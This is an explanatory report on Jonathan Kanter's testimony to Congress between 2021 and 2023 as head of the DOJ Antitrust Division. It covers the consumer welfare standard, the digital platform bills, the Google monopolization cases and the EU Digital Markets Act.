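# Jonathan Kanter's testimony to Congress on technology platforms and AI, 2021 to 2024

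## The office, the law and the confirmation hearing of October 2021

Jonathan Kanter is an American competition lawyer who headed the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice from November 2021 to December 2024. The Antitrust Division ("the Division") enforces federal competition law in civil and criminal cases. It sues companies that abuse a monopoly, goes to court to stop mergers, and prosecutes people who fix prices or rig bids. The president nominates its head, who holds the rank of assistant attorney general, and the Senate confirms or rejects the nominee. Kanter came to the post as a known critic of the largest technology companies. Members of Congress questioned him about those companies and many other subjects at three hearings.

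| Date | Body | Occasion | Written answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2021 | Senate Judiciary Committee (full committee) | Confirmation hearing | Kanter's own, to nine senators |
| 20 September 2022 | Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Competition Policy, Antitrust, and Consumer Rights | Oversight of antitrust enforcement | The Department of Justice's, to ten senators |
| 14 November 2023 | House Judiciary Subcommittee on the Administrative State, Regulatory Reform, and Antitrust | Oversight of the Division | None when the House printed the record in 2024 |

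### The statutes and the two agencies

Two statutes matter most when the Division looks at a technology company. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which dates from 1890, forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by unlawful means. Size alone is not an offence, so the government has to prove conduct that shuts rivals out, as it sought to do in the suit it filed against Google in October 2020. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" allows the government to stop a merger based on a forecast, before any harm occurs. After his confirmation hearing, Kanter told Mike Lee of Utah, the senior Republican on the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, in *Questions for the Record* that Section 7 reaches only the harm caused by the merger itself. Other conduct that hurts workers would have to come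 under Section 2, or under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between companies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a separate agency whose commissioners decide by vote, enforces much of the same law, though only the Division can bring criminal charges. Companies that plan a large merger notify both agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies agree which of them will take the case, a step they call clearance. If the staff see a possible problem, they send a demand for more information, called a "second request". Lee worried about infighting and delay over clearance, and he and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had a bill to put all the work under one agency. Kanter, who began his career at the FTC, promised to cooperate and left it to Congress to allocate powers between the agencies. Two years later, Representative Victoria Spartz, an Indiana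 Republican, asked him how he would redesign the arrangement. He joked that his children would answer "new phone, who dis?", then deferred to Congress again. The exchange is in the House Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of the Department of Justice Antitrust Division* (2024), the printed transcript of the 2023 hearing.

### Statements, testimony and written answers

Before a hearing, the witness files a prepared statement, usually much longer than there is time to read out. In 2023 the subcommittee's chair, Thomas Massie, put Kanter's whole statement into the record and gave him five minutes to summarise it. A prepared statement is good evidence of the position a department has chosen to take, but it is written before anyone at the hearing has questioned the witness about that position.

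Oral testimony is better evidence of what the witness himself thinks, or at least of what he will not say. Massie swore Kanter in under penalty of perjury. Members then had five minutes each, which is short enough for a practised witness to avoid answering an awkward question until time runs out.

Questions for the record, which members send in writing after the hearing, have no such time limit. In 2021 Kanter disclosed that attorneys from his own firm and the Department of Justice had helped prepare first drafts of his answers, but said he had kept complete editorial control. After the 2022 hearing, the department sent the answers in its own name. The official who signed the covering letter apologised for the delay and noted that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, had no objection to sending the letter. Many of those answers still use "I", so they are best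 read as Kanter's views after others had reviewed them.

### The hearing of 6 October 2021

Kanter first appeared before the full Judiciary Committee, which handles nominations, rather than its antitrust subcommittee. Grassley (2021), in *Grassley Opening Remarks at Hearing on Nominations*, counted five judicial nominees besides him, and the programme in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nominations* (2021) listed four of them on Kanter's panel, so senators had to divide their time among the nominees.

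After working at the FTC, Kanter was a partner at two national law firms and then founded his own, which worked to promote antitrust enforcement, according to Brookings' *Jonathan Kanter*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, listed Microsoft, Yelp and smaller technology companies among the clients he had represented against Google. She asked what he would do if Google sought his recusal, as it later did. He wrote that he would consult the Justice Department's ethics officials.

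None of this lost him much Republican support. Nine former heads of the Division, who had served under presidents of both parties between 1976 and 2021, signed a letter supporting him. In it, Baker, Litvack and colleagues vouched for his qualities, having watched him work for almost 25 years, but did not endorse his views and warned that some of them might disagree with his decisions. The committee also had letters from the consumer group Public Citizen and from Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer. Tillis pledged his support at the hearing, as Treasury & Risk's *With Bipartisan Support, DOJ Antitrust Nominee Vows Aggressive Enforcement* (2021) reported.

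Senators asked Kanter about one industry after another rather than concentrating on Big Tech, and he promised vigorous enforcement in each, according to Reuters' *U.S. Justice Dept antitrust nominee says he is eager to tackle more* (2021). He was most enthusiastic about the labour market, which he said he was "eager" to work on. Critics blamed non-compete agreements for keeping people in jobs they wanted to leave. Bloomberg's *Biden Antitrust Nominee Vows Enforcement to Benefit Workers* quotes his promise of a programme "that protects workers from anticompetitive abuses".

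In written questions, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the committee's senior Republican, asked about farming and about pharmacy benefit managers, the intermediaries between drug makers and insurers. Ted Cruz of Texas, also in writing, noted that the four largest meatpackers had raised their share of the market from 70 percent in 1988 to 85 percent. Kanter promised to make agriculture a high priority and drug markets an important one, but he did not name any company he would pursue or any step he would take.

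Lee asked about political influence. Kanter replied that it "should not be a relevant factor" in deciding whether to bring a case, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Nominee Kanter Says He Plans “Vigorous” Antitrust Enforcement During Hearing*, which took the quotation from the Washington Post. Concern about such influence predated the hearing. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, complained in a written question the following year that he had been trying since 2019 to learn whether politics had influenced the Division's investigation of four carmakers that had agreed fuel-emission terms with California. The concern continued after Kanter left office. The Senate confirmed Gail Slater to the same post by 78 votes to 19, and she lost it after resisting a settlement that the Trump administration wanted, according to the consultancy FGS Global's *Candeub confirmation hearing sharpens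 the enforcement agenda, leaves the independence question open*. Alford, a former official of the Division, has since testified to "abuse of prosecutorial discretion" in its settlement with the concert and ticketing company Live Nation. Kanter's answer was right in principle, but it contained no safeguard that would bind a successor, and Lee, at least as reported, had not asked for one.

Kanter would not commit himself on pending legislation. When Grassley asked for his view of a bill to let the government sue the OPEC oil cartel, Kanter said he would need to evaluate it with the Division's staff. When Grassley asked whether Congress had to pass new laws to deal with Big Tech, Kanter deferred to Congress. By the autumn of 2022 he was backing bills on digital platforms by name, so his earlier reticence had more to do with being a nominee than with his character. He was also reticent about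 enforcement. He began about a dozen of his written answers by explaining that he was not yet at the department and would not comment on possible cases. He gave one of these answers when Cruz asked whether the Google suit would be a top priority. He answered six questions from Cruz about political bias on search engines and social media by saying that he had not reviewed all the relevant evidence.

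These written answers do not mention AI. The closest topic was data. Kanter told Grassley that harm to users' privacy may count as a competitive harm, because data and privacy are central to many technology companies' business. Lee argued that people give up personal data in exchange for "free" services, and Kanter agreed that enforcers may need to measure what users get in return. Both points would apply to a company that gathers data to train AI models, but neither Kanter nor the senators made that connection.

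The committee approved the nomination by voice vote, as PYMNTS reported, and the full Senate confirmed Kanter on 16 November 2021.

### The consumer welfare standard

Kanter was asked at hearing after hearing whether he accepted the consumer welfare standard, the view that conduct breaks competition law only if it harms consumers. Much of the dispute over the standard is about whether harm means more than higher prices. Kirkwood writes in *Antitrust's Fairness Goal* that most courts and commentators support the standard, but that Kanter and Lina Khan, the Biden-era chair of the FTC, rejected it.

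Defenders of the consumer welfare standard value it mainly as a restraint on judges and officials. Before it took hold, courts thought antitrust law served various conflicting goals, and Ginsburg (2023) calls its acceptance a hard-won victory for the rule of law. The Global Antitrust Institute's *GAI Comment on the Consumer Welfare Standard* (2018) argues that enforcers who have to meet a single objective measure must support their cases with sound economics.

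Senators quoted a 2017 speech to the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, in which Kanter had called the standard "out of step" and "narrow" and had declined to "turn over the keys to antitrust to economists". He was milder before the committee, testifying that the standard could take in "many factors beyond price", such as quality, innovation and consumer choice. Lee asked him whether the problem was less the standard than judges who had used it to "entertain speculative economic analysis". Kanter agreed, according to AdExchanger's *DOJ Antitrust Nominee Jonathan Kanter Faces Senators On Big Tech*.

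Kanter and Lee were closer in their views than their labels suggest. In his introduction to a new edition of *The Antitrust Paradox*, Robert Bork's case for consumer welfare, Lee had complained that economics had come to play too large a part in antitrust.

Kanter told Grassley and Senator Josh Hawley in writing, using identical words, that he had voiced concerns that the standard's application was "inconsistent, vague, and insufficient to keep pace with market realities". Grassley had also asked for a detailed account of what Kanter would replace it with, and Kanter answered with a sentence or two about protecting "competition and the competitive process" with modern analytical tools.

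Kanter went further once in office. In a May 2022 speech to the New York City Bar Association, published by the department as *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, he objected to reducing cases to econometric estimates of how particular conduct affects price or output, an approach he called the "central planning standard". Lee read the speech as a call to abandon consumer welfare, and objected in writing after the September hearing.

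A company can hurt its rivals by cutting prices and winning customers, or by tying up every supplier they need. Judges have to tell these apart, and Lee's point was that the consumer welfare standard exists to help them do so. Using the phrase "competition and the competitive process" instead leaves competition undefined. Lee asked how such a vague phrase improved on the old one. He wanted a list of every factor besides consumer welfare that a judge should consider, and asked what would keep the analysis from becoming a balancing of political interests.

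Kanter replied with examples rather than a list. He wrote that higher consumer prices are often a good indication of harm, but that in other cases the indication may be lower wages or damage to a company's trading partners. Some conduct, he wrote, may damage the competitive process even when its effect on any one group is hard to measure. On politics, he told Lee in two sentences that central planning is inconsistent with competition and that antitrust law therefore promotes competition. He gave a fuller answer to Cruz, who had quoted his remark that consumer welfare was "a catch phrase, not a standard". Kanter told him that a standard requires broad agreement on its meaning, and that decades of use had not produced any. He said enforcers should not promote some values at the expense of others or weigh one group's gains against another's losses. Congress had chosen competition, he said, and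 the benefits to consumers, workers and democracy flow from that.

At a House hearing in 2023, Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, asked Kanter whether the antitrust laws cover harms other than higher prices. She suspected large investment firms of colluding to force environmental and social policies on American business. Such collusion might never raise prices, so a broad reading of harm suited her. Kanter readily agreed that the laws protect quality, innovation and choice. Hageman then read his 2021 testimony back to him, had him confirm that he had told the truth both times, and yielded her time. She may have hoped to catch him in a contradiction, but the two statements matched.

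His exchange with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican who had sponsored antitrust bills aimed at technology companies, fits the 2021 testimony less well. Buck asked who had developed the standard. "It was not Congress," Kanter said. When Buck suggested the courts, Kanter asked which one, and said that if you put the question to five antitrust lawyers you will often get six answers. He used the line again with Spartz later in the hearing. It also appears in a Department of Justice paper on the goals of antitrust, with "experts" in place of "lawyers", next to a complaint that every criticism of the standard brings a new definition of it. In 2021 Kanter had used the standard's flexibility to reassure senators, but by 2023 it was his reason for saying that there was no standard at all. The two views don't contradict each other, and his written answers had used the word "vague", but a senator who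 voted for him on the strength of his oral testimony could fairly have expected milder criticism of the standard.

Kanter's reply to Lee succeeds on one point but fails on politics, where he had a better answer available. In 2021 he had told Lee that courts do not generally accept benefits in one market as an excuse for a merger that breaks the law in another. Combined with his reply to Cruz, this gives a usable rule that a judge who finds a merger will depress wages stops there, without deciding whether cheaper goods make up for it. Lower pay is also about as easy to measure as a higher price. In 2022 the Division won a case against the merger of the publishers Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster, arguing that authors would earn less.

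Kanter's standard fails in his last category, harm with no readily quantifiable effect on anybody. A judge in such a case has only the words "competitive process" to go on, and Lee had asked what they mean. Lawyers disagree about consumer welfare as well, but Kanter's own test is that a standard requires broad agreement, and his replacement does no better. Glick et al. treat the idea as a standard in its own right, the "Protect Competition Standard", and compare it with consumer welfare at length, which Kanter did not attempt for Lee.

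Hovenkamp (2023), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that people who invoke consumer welfare rarely measure it, and instead estimate changes in price or output. He proposes that antitrust policy aim for the largest output a market can sustain, counting quality and unrestrained innovation as output along with quantity. This would have served both men, because it covers much of what Kanter said a price test misses and still gives the judge something to measure.

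## The Senate oversight hearing of September 2022: platforms and new legislation

Kanter returned to the Senate on 20 September 2022, ten months into the job. He appeared beside Lina Khan of the FTC before the antitrust subcommittee, with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, presiding, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of Federal Enforcement of the Antitrust Laws* (2022). Republicans directed most of their criticism at Khan, and Kanter "got off easier", as Marx (2022) put it in *On Capitol Hill, antitrust bills advance as Khan stumbles*. Lee accused Khan of letting enforcement decline and staff morale sink, and Cruz called it "plainly illegal" for the FTC to count votes that a commissioner had cast before he left, as The Washington Times (2022) reported.

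Kanter's prepared statement and the written answers that the department sent in January 2023 give the fullest account of his thinking about technology companies at this time. AI does not come up in either document or in Klobuchar's published exchange with the two witnesses.

### The shortage of cases

In *Statement of Jonathan Kanter*, Kanter (2022) started from the roughly 20 years between the department's last major monopolization case and its October 2020 suit against Google. The earlier case concerned Microsoft's use of Windows to undermine Netscape, the maker of a rival web browser. American courts interpret Section 2 one case at a time, so judges had few rulings on the digital markets that had grown up since. Kanter told Klobuchar that with more staff the Division could bring more cases to a conclusion, and that the resulting precedents would let the law "keep pace with a modern economy".

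His count covers only the Justice Department. The FTC sued the chip designer Qualcomm in 2017, and private companies can also sue under Section 2, so judges had more recent material than he implied, though little of it was about digital platforms. He also relied on the older cases when it suited him. Tillis asked how the Division would decide whether to prosecute monopolization as a crime, and whether it would publish guidance for businesses. The reply promised no new guidance and referred businesses to the department's general principles for charging companies and to "hundreds of precedents on Section 2 dating back over a century". But if those precedents have too little to do with modern markets to guide a judge, they can hardly give a software company fair warning of a criminal charge.

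Tillis also asked what Kanter had meant by saying that the department had deliberately underenforced the law. Kanter wrote that forty years earlier, lawyers opposed to antitrust enforcement had urged officials to err on the side of doing too little. They believed that monopolies correct themselves, presumably because high profits attract competitors, while a mistaken court ruling stays on the books. Kanter rejected both beliefs. He wrote that monopolies last because they shut rivals out and manipulate regulation, and that courts can revisit their mistakes. On the second point, he quoted Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in a 2021 case about college athletes: "If those market realities change, so may the legal analysis."

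His point about monopolies is the stronger of the two. If courts corrected their errors readily, he would have had less need to ask Congress for new statutes. He also did not fully answer the question. He showed that some lawyers had recommended deliberate underenforcement, but he did not name any official who had followed the advice or any case the department had dropped because of it.

### Moats

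Kanter then described dominant platforms as gatekeepers, meaning digital services such as app stores and search engines that other businesses must use to reach customers. He argued that they build "moats" to protect themselves by buying young companies before these can become rivals, imposing one-sided contracts on their trading partners, and favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them, a practice known as self-preferencing. These tactics, he said, create "kill zones" around the core monopoly, where new products and business models struggle to emerge.

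He gave no examples in that passage, but court cases of the time provide some. The FTC was suing Meta to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, as Marx reported. In its suit against Google, the department cited the billions of dollars a year that Google paid Apple, LG and others to make its search engine the default on their devices, according to Shepardson (2023) in *Justice Department official cleared to oversee Google probes*. At the hearing, Grassley pressed the two agencies on farming and prescription drugs. He was also trying to curb self-preferencing, in which platforms put their own products ahead of those of small businesses that need the platform to reach customers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Presses Justice Dept, FTC on Need for Vigorous Antitrust Enforcement* (2022).

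All these practices can have innocent explanations. Many founders hope to sell their start-up to a large company, and that prospect helps them raise money. Supermarkets sell their own brands next to everyone else's. Google argued that its agreements left phone makers free to promote rival search engines. A judge has to distinguish moats from ordinary business, and Kanter's statement offers little help with that. Its footnotes on this point cite his own speech and a letter from his own department, but no study of how often such tactics keep competitors out. Kanter used the image again in October 2022, when he told the Division's staff about "digital gatekeepers building competitive moats", in remarks printed in The Capitol Forum's *The Antitrust Agenda* (2022).

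Kanter had one remedy for acquisitions that did not need Congress, because the Division and the FTC were rewriting their merger guidelines, which explain how they judge a deal. The agencies had received more than 5,000 comments, compared with about a hundred in the previous review in 2010. Cruz asked why the Division had not joined the FTC in withdrawing the 2020 guidelines on vertical mergers, which combine companies at different stages of a supply chain. Kanter answered that the Division shared the FTC's objections but wanted to replace the guidelines rather than simply withdraw them. In answers to Blumenthal and Whitehouse, the Department of Justice mentioned protecting workers from acquisitions by dominant technology firms.

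### Lawsuits and briefs

Kanter wanted the Division to go to court more often and settle less. When Lee asked about mergers, he replied that the Division's duty was "to litigate, not settle", unless a remedy fully prevented the harm. In cases about digital markets, he said, the Division would consider privacy and innovation as well as price. He also thought such cases were worth bringing because they make judges "wrestle with the realities of today's markets".

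The Division also filed amicus briefs in cases that others had brought. It supported neither side in the appeal over Apple's control of iPhone apps, which Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had challenged, and it backed New York and other states when they appealed the dismissal of their case against Facebook. In both appeals, it argued that the lower court had misread Section 2 in ways that would hamper enforcement if other judges adopted the same reading.

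Briefs cost far less than a lawsuit, but courts need not defer to them. In the last week of April 2023, both appeals courts ruled largely for the companies, although the judges in Epic's case found some legal errors in the lower court's decision. Kanter's theory that more litigation would modernise the law leaves out the risk that a lost appeal also sets a precedent, which binds the lower courts in that circuit.

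### The two platform bills

Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Kanter whether new legal tools would help, and he answered "absolutely yes", according to the transcript in her office's *Kanter and FTC Chair Khan also underscored the need for additional enforcement*. He reminded her that the Justice Department had already sent a "full-throated letter" supporting the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, her bill with Senator Grassley.

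That bill covered only the largest platforms. It would have barred them from favouring their own products, or applying their terms of service unequally to similar businesses, where this would materially harm competition. It would also have barred them from using a seller's private data to compete against that seller. The Judiciary Committee had approved the bill by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022.

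The Open App Markets Act, from Blumenthal, Blackburn and Klobuchar, dealt with the app stores run by Apple and Google, which took as much as 30 percent of some sales. It would have barred the companies from forcing developers to use the store's own payment system or punishing them for offering lower prices elsewhere. It would also have let phone owners install apps from outside the official store. The committee approved it by 20 votes to 2 in February 2022. Kanter called the bill important, but did not include it near the start of his statement, where he listed bills he urged Congress to pass.

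In written answers to Cotton, Grassley, Blumenthal and Blackburn, Kanter said that legislation aimed at digital markets would "greatly enhance" the government's ability to challenge the largest platforms. He told Cotton and Grassley that it would make such challenges more "timely and cost-effective". His brief explanation was that Congress would identify the worst conduct and prohibit it. In an ordinary Section 2 case, the government must define a market, prove that the company has monopoly power in it and show that particular conduct unlawfully shut out rivals. Each stage requires economists and years of argument. A statute that names the platforms and the forbidden conduct would remove only some of that work, since Klobuchar's bill still required proof of harm to competition for some of its main prohibitions.

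Cotton had asked whether litigation can be inadequate because courts take so long. Kanter did not answer yes or no, but discussed the bills and the Division's shortage of money, then praised Cotton's bill on disclosing foreign subsidies. The Google suit would have been a good example of delay, since it took almost three years to reach trial, in September 2023.

Grassley asked whether existing law was "adequate or inadequate" for the technology industry. Kanter used neither word, but he answered more firmly than he had in 2021, when he left the matter to Congress. He now said that enforcement would benefit from legislation clarifying which kinds of discriminatory, exclusionary and self-preferencing conduct Congress considers harmful. Blackburn asked whether the bills would save the government resources, and Kanter offered no estimate. Much of his reply to her repeats the prepared statement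 word for word, and the same passage about app stores appears in his answers to Blumenthal and Lee.

He was more cautious about Lee's own proposal, the Competition and Transparency in Digital Advertising Act. When asked whether it would help consumers and the Division, he agreed that transparency was crucial and offered technical assistance, but he did not endorse the bill. The Division was about to sue Google over advertising technology, which may explain his caution.

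Opponents thought the bills would damage services that people liked. Google argued that a ban on self-preferencing could stop it from showing its own maps and other useful features in search results. Apple said that apps from outside its store would expose iPhone owners to malware and loss of privacy. Some Democrats worried instead that a platform might be sued for treating businesses unequally if it removed hateful or false material. Klobuchar's bill let companies defend conduct that protected safety or privacy, but critics doubted that this went far enough.

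NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued in *Promoting Competition And Fostering Opportunity For American Consumers* (2021) that Congress should give the agencies enough money to enforce existing law before writing new laws. Kanter agreed that the agencies needed more money, and Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s Antitrust Chiefs Seek Funds for Strong Enforcement* (2022) reported that he and Khan described themselves as "outgunned". But a bigger budget does not clarify how Section 2 applies to an app store, so NetChoice's proposal addresses only half of his complaint. A better argument against him came in August 2024, when the department won its search case against Google under the 1890 statute, which suggests that the old law can work against a digital monopoly, if slowly.

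Neither platform bill got a vote in the full Senate, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Klobuchar complained at the hearing that the companies fighting her bill had at least 2,700 lawyers and lobbyists, while her side had three lawyers. Nine days after the hearing, the House voted 242 to 184 for measures that Kanter supported on merger fees, foreign subsidies and the venue of state lawsuits, and these became law in December 2022. Lobbying therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the platform bills' failure. The measures that passed did not affect the platforms' daily business, which probably made them easier to pass.

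Klobuchar's subcommittee held another hearing on the subject on 7 March 2023, printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Reining in Dominant Digital Platforms* (2023). She and Grassley reintroduced their bill that June, but it did not pass. Blackburn, Blumenthal and others reintroduced the app store bill in June 2025. It had not become law by the end of that year, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before January 2027.

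### Questions about particular companies

Kanter was much less forthcoming when a question touched on a company he might be investigating. Five of the written answers cite the department's policy of neither confirming nor denying investigations. One of them went to Blumenthal, who had asked what conduct involving web browsers would indicate abuse and what remedies might suit it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had just published a report on how Apple, Google and Microsoft use their operating systems to promote their own browsers. After citing the policy, Kanter described the general danger of dominant platforms and did not mention browsers again.

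The Microsoft case had centered on this kind of conduct, and Kanter could have summarized what the courts decided there without disclosing any investigation. Still, the policy was more than an excuse, because the Division did sue Apple over its control of the iPhone in March 2024. Two months later it sued Live Nation, about which Blumenthal had received the same reply.

Kanter's answer to Lee's question about Amazon was longer but no more informative. The question concerned JEDI, a Pentagon contract for cloud computing (storage and processing power rented over the internet). Lee and Buck had written to the Justice Department and the Pentagon's inspector general in 2021. They suspected that former Amazon consultants working at the Pentagon had steered the bidding towards Amazon, and Lee asked Kanter to commit to looking into it. Amazon had lost the contract to Microsoft in 2019, and the Pentagon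 cancelled it in 2021, but Lee was concerned about whether a company could become dominant by corrupting government purchasing.

Kanter cited the policy and then described the Procurement Collusion Strike Force, a group of prosecutors and investigators that the Division set up in 2019. It had trained over 23,000 people and opened more than 60 criminal investigations. These figures do not address Lee's worry about officials who favour one supplier, because the strike force mainly pursues suppliers who secretly agree on their bids. Kanter promised vigorous enforcement against efforts to corrupt procurement but did not mention Amazon or cloud computing.

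### The recusal dispute

Kanter cited "our ongoing Google case" to the subcommittee as an example of the Division's work against digital monopolies. He was apparently barred from working on it at the time. Google had asked the department in November 2021 to consider recusing him because he had worked for Google's critics. By May 2022 the department had kept him off Google investigations while it decided, according to a Bloomberg report that Shepardson cites.

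After the hearing, Lee asked where the review stood, who had the final say and when a decision would come. Kanter replied that the department consults its ethics officials and considers the facts of each case. "Beyond that I cannot comment," he wrote. Tillis asked whether Google's complaint had any merit. Kanter promised to enforce the law impartially and left the decision to the responsible officials.

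The file containing these answers is dated 17 January 2023. Four days earlier, Bloomberg Law's *DOJ's Kanter Cleared to Work on Google Cases Despite Objections* (2023) had reported that the department had cleared Kanter, so Lee could have learned more from the news than from the department's reply. A footnote in the answers cites a web page visited in October 2022, so officials had probably drafted them months before and never updated them. The department declined to comment on the clearance, so its reasons remained private.

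On 24 January the government filed its second monopolization suit against Google, this one over advertising technology, according to Law360's docket. Google then used its objection to Kanter as a legal defence, arguing in a filing quoted by Legal Dive that his "deep-seated bias" violated its constitutional right to a neutral prosecutor. It also argued that the government was enforcing the law selectively. Google sought records of Kanter's advocacy and his dealings with former clients, which the department called "invasive and irrelevant", according to Legal Newsline's *Judge rejects Google's bias claims in DOJ's antitrust case*.

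Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected both defences on 15 September 2023, so Google could no longer use Kanter's past clients to defeat the suit. Bloomberg's *Google Barred From Claim DOJ's Kanter Is Biased in Ad Tech Feud* (2023) reported that she called the bias claim a "red herring defense" and said that the whole Department of Justice had brought the case. The facts supported her, since the matter had spanned two administrations and two acting heads of the Division and had involved dozens of career prosecutors. Yet she also raised questions about Kanter's future part in the case, according to Perlman's *DOJ Gets Google's Bias Defense Cut In Ad Tech Case* (2023).

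## The House oversight hearing of November 2023: Google, Europe, the court record and staff

On 14 November 2023, two months after Brinkema's ruling, Kanter testified alone before the House antitrust subcommittee. Republicans had controlled the House since January, but members' treatment of him did not closely follow party lines. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, was one of his warmest supporters, while Lou Correa of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked some of the hardest questions.

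### Google

Jim Jordan of Ohio, the Republican who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, opened the hearing by complaining that the Division kept losing. Gaetz responded by taking Kanter through the early rulings in the two Google suits, then asked, "are you tired of winning?" He feared that companies like Google would come to "define the nature of truth itself". He also told Kanter, "I think you are doing a good job," adding that it pained him to say so of anyone at the Justice Department.

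Kanter said one case had "succeeded on a summary judgment" and the other had survived a motion to dismiss. Both are preliminary stages. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a violation of the law. At summary judgment, the judge decides whether there is enough of a factual dispute to need a trial. "Succeeded" was generous, because Judge Amit Mehta had thrown out part of the search case in August 2023 before sending the rest to trial.

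Massie said that in 11 years none of his 750,000 constituents had asked him to do something about Google. He added that Google's was not among the search engines on his phone. The Washington Times (2023) took his remarks to mean that House Republicans would not help the department if it lost in court.

The lack of complaints from Massie's constituents is weak evidence that Google does no harm, because they pay nothing to search and, on the government's theory, the people overcharged are advertisers. Few voters could have known about the payments at the centre of the case either. Mary Gay Scanlon, a Pennsylvania Democrat, pointed out that only the trial had revealed the $26 billion Google spent in 2021 to be the default search engine on iPhones and most browsers.

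Massie made a stronger case about priorities. He wanted help for passengers at the Cincinnati airport, which is in his Kentucky district, and for farmers who depend on the four big meatpackers. Jeff Van Drew, a New Jersey Republican, wanted the Division to look at the fees that Visa and Mastercard set for credit card payments. Kanter would not comment on particular companies, but in September 2024 the Division sued Visa, though over debit cards.

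Kanter also declined to discuss the Google suits, because both were pending and one was on trial "right down the street". Justice Department lawyers are supposed to avoid public statements that could influence a case. Kanter had another reason to be careful, because Google had spent part of that year trying to use his earlier advocacy as a legal defence. He still gave his general view when Gaetz asked why Americans should worry about a company that combines search with advertising brokerage, quoting Senator John Sherman's warning against enduring "a king" over the necessities of life.

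The government has since won both cases but failed to break up Google in either. Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly. In September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement if the contracts were not exclusive. Both sides appealed. Enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google replied that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

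In the advertising case, Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had unlawfully monopolized two markets for the technology websites use to sell advertising space. By September 2026 she had refused to break up that business and instead ordered changes in how Google runs it, as reported in Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. Google is appealing, and the department has left open whether it will appeal the refusal to order a breakup. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the Division and the FTC have failed in all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

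When Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked Kanter why he preferred trials to settlements, he said he would not put "the risk of a failed remedy" on the public. But a trial doesn't remove that risk. The Division litigated both Google cases to judgment, and the public now depends on rules of conduct that two judges chose over the stronger remedies the government wanted.

### What Congress should do about big tech

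Buck had been the subcommittee's senior Republican in the previous Congress, when it worked on the platform bills. He led up to his question by asking whether a series of famous antitrust cases had increased competition and lowered prices. Kanter said yes to each, including "the U.S. Steel case, 1948". The government lost that case when the Supreme Court allowed U.S. Steel to buy Consolidated Steel.

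Buck then asked what Kanter would prioritize if Congress legislated on big tech. Kanter named no bill, saying that writing the law was the prerogative of Congress. He recalled that the department had given its views on pending legislation in the last Congress, including bills Buck had sponsored. He gave Scanlon much the same answer and offered to share those views again through the department's Office of Legislative Affairs.

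Fourteen months earlier, Kanter had endorsed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act by name, in his 2022 statement and at that year's hearing, according to Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. The bill was pending again when Buck, a sympathetic Republican, asked him for a list, but Kanter did not give one. He may have lacked clearance to speak for the administration on bills in the new Congress, or he may have seen little point in pressing a chairman who did not consider Google a problem. Buck sent written questions afterwards, but the House printed the record before any reply arrived.

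### Europe and the trade letter

Correa complained about the Digital Markets Act, a European Union law that sets rules in advance for gatekeeper platforms, including limits on self-preferencing. The European Commission, which enforces the law, had named the first gatekeepers in September 2023. Correa said that 21 of the 22 services on its list belonged to American firms and the other was TikTok. He concluded that Europe was targeting American companies, and he wanted to know whether the Justice Department had encouraged it.

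His numbers show how heavily the law affects American companies, but they do not prove discrimination. The law identifies gatekeepers mainly by size and number of users, and few European platforms are large enough to qualify. Correa could still argue that European lawmakers knew their thresholds would apply mainly to American companies.

Correa asked three times whether the department had weighed in. Kanter called the designations "purely a matter for the European Commission". He said the Division had sent an "observer" for a few weeks, after the Europeans had written the rules, to learn how the rules might affect enforcement at home. Correa was not satisfied and asked, "We just observed and didn't opine?" Kanter said the Division coordinated regularly under every administration, and cited a letter in which the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had asked for more coordination.

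In his prepared statement, Kanter had instead called the person a "liaison", sent to understand the law's impact and "to enable us to advocate for U.S. interests in its implementation". The two accounts are compatible if the liaison gathered information for others to use. But the written account was a much better answer to Correa's worry that the administration had stopped standing up for American companies. Kanter may have avoided the word "advocate" in his oral testimony because it would have prompted members to ask what the Division had advocated. He never said whether anyone from the department had discussed the designations with European officials.

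Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked Kanter about a letter that he and Khan had sent to the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, on 22 March 2023. The letter was about the competition chapter of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a trade arrangement that the Biden administration was negotiating with Asian and Pacific countries. Jordan had accused Kanter of using those talks to strip American companies of due-process protections abroad. The department had released the letter with much of it blacked out, and Issa asked Kanter to paraphrase the third paragraph. Kanter instead referred him to the Office of Legislative Affairs, which he believed had briefed congressional staff in confidence.

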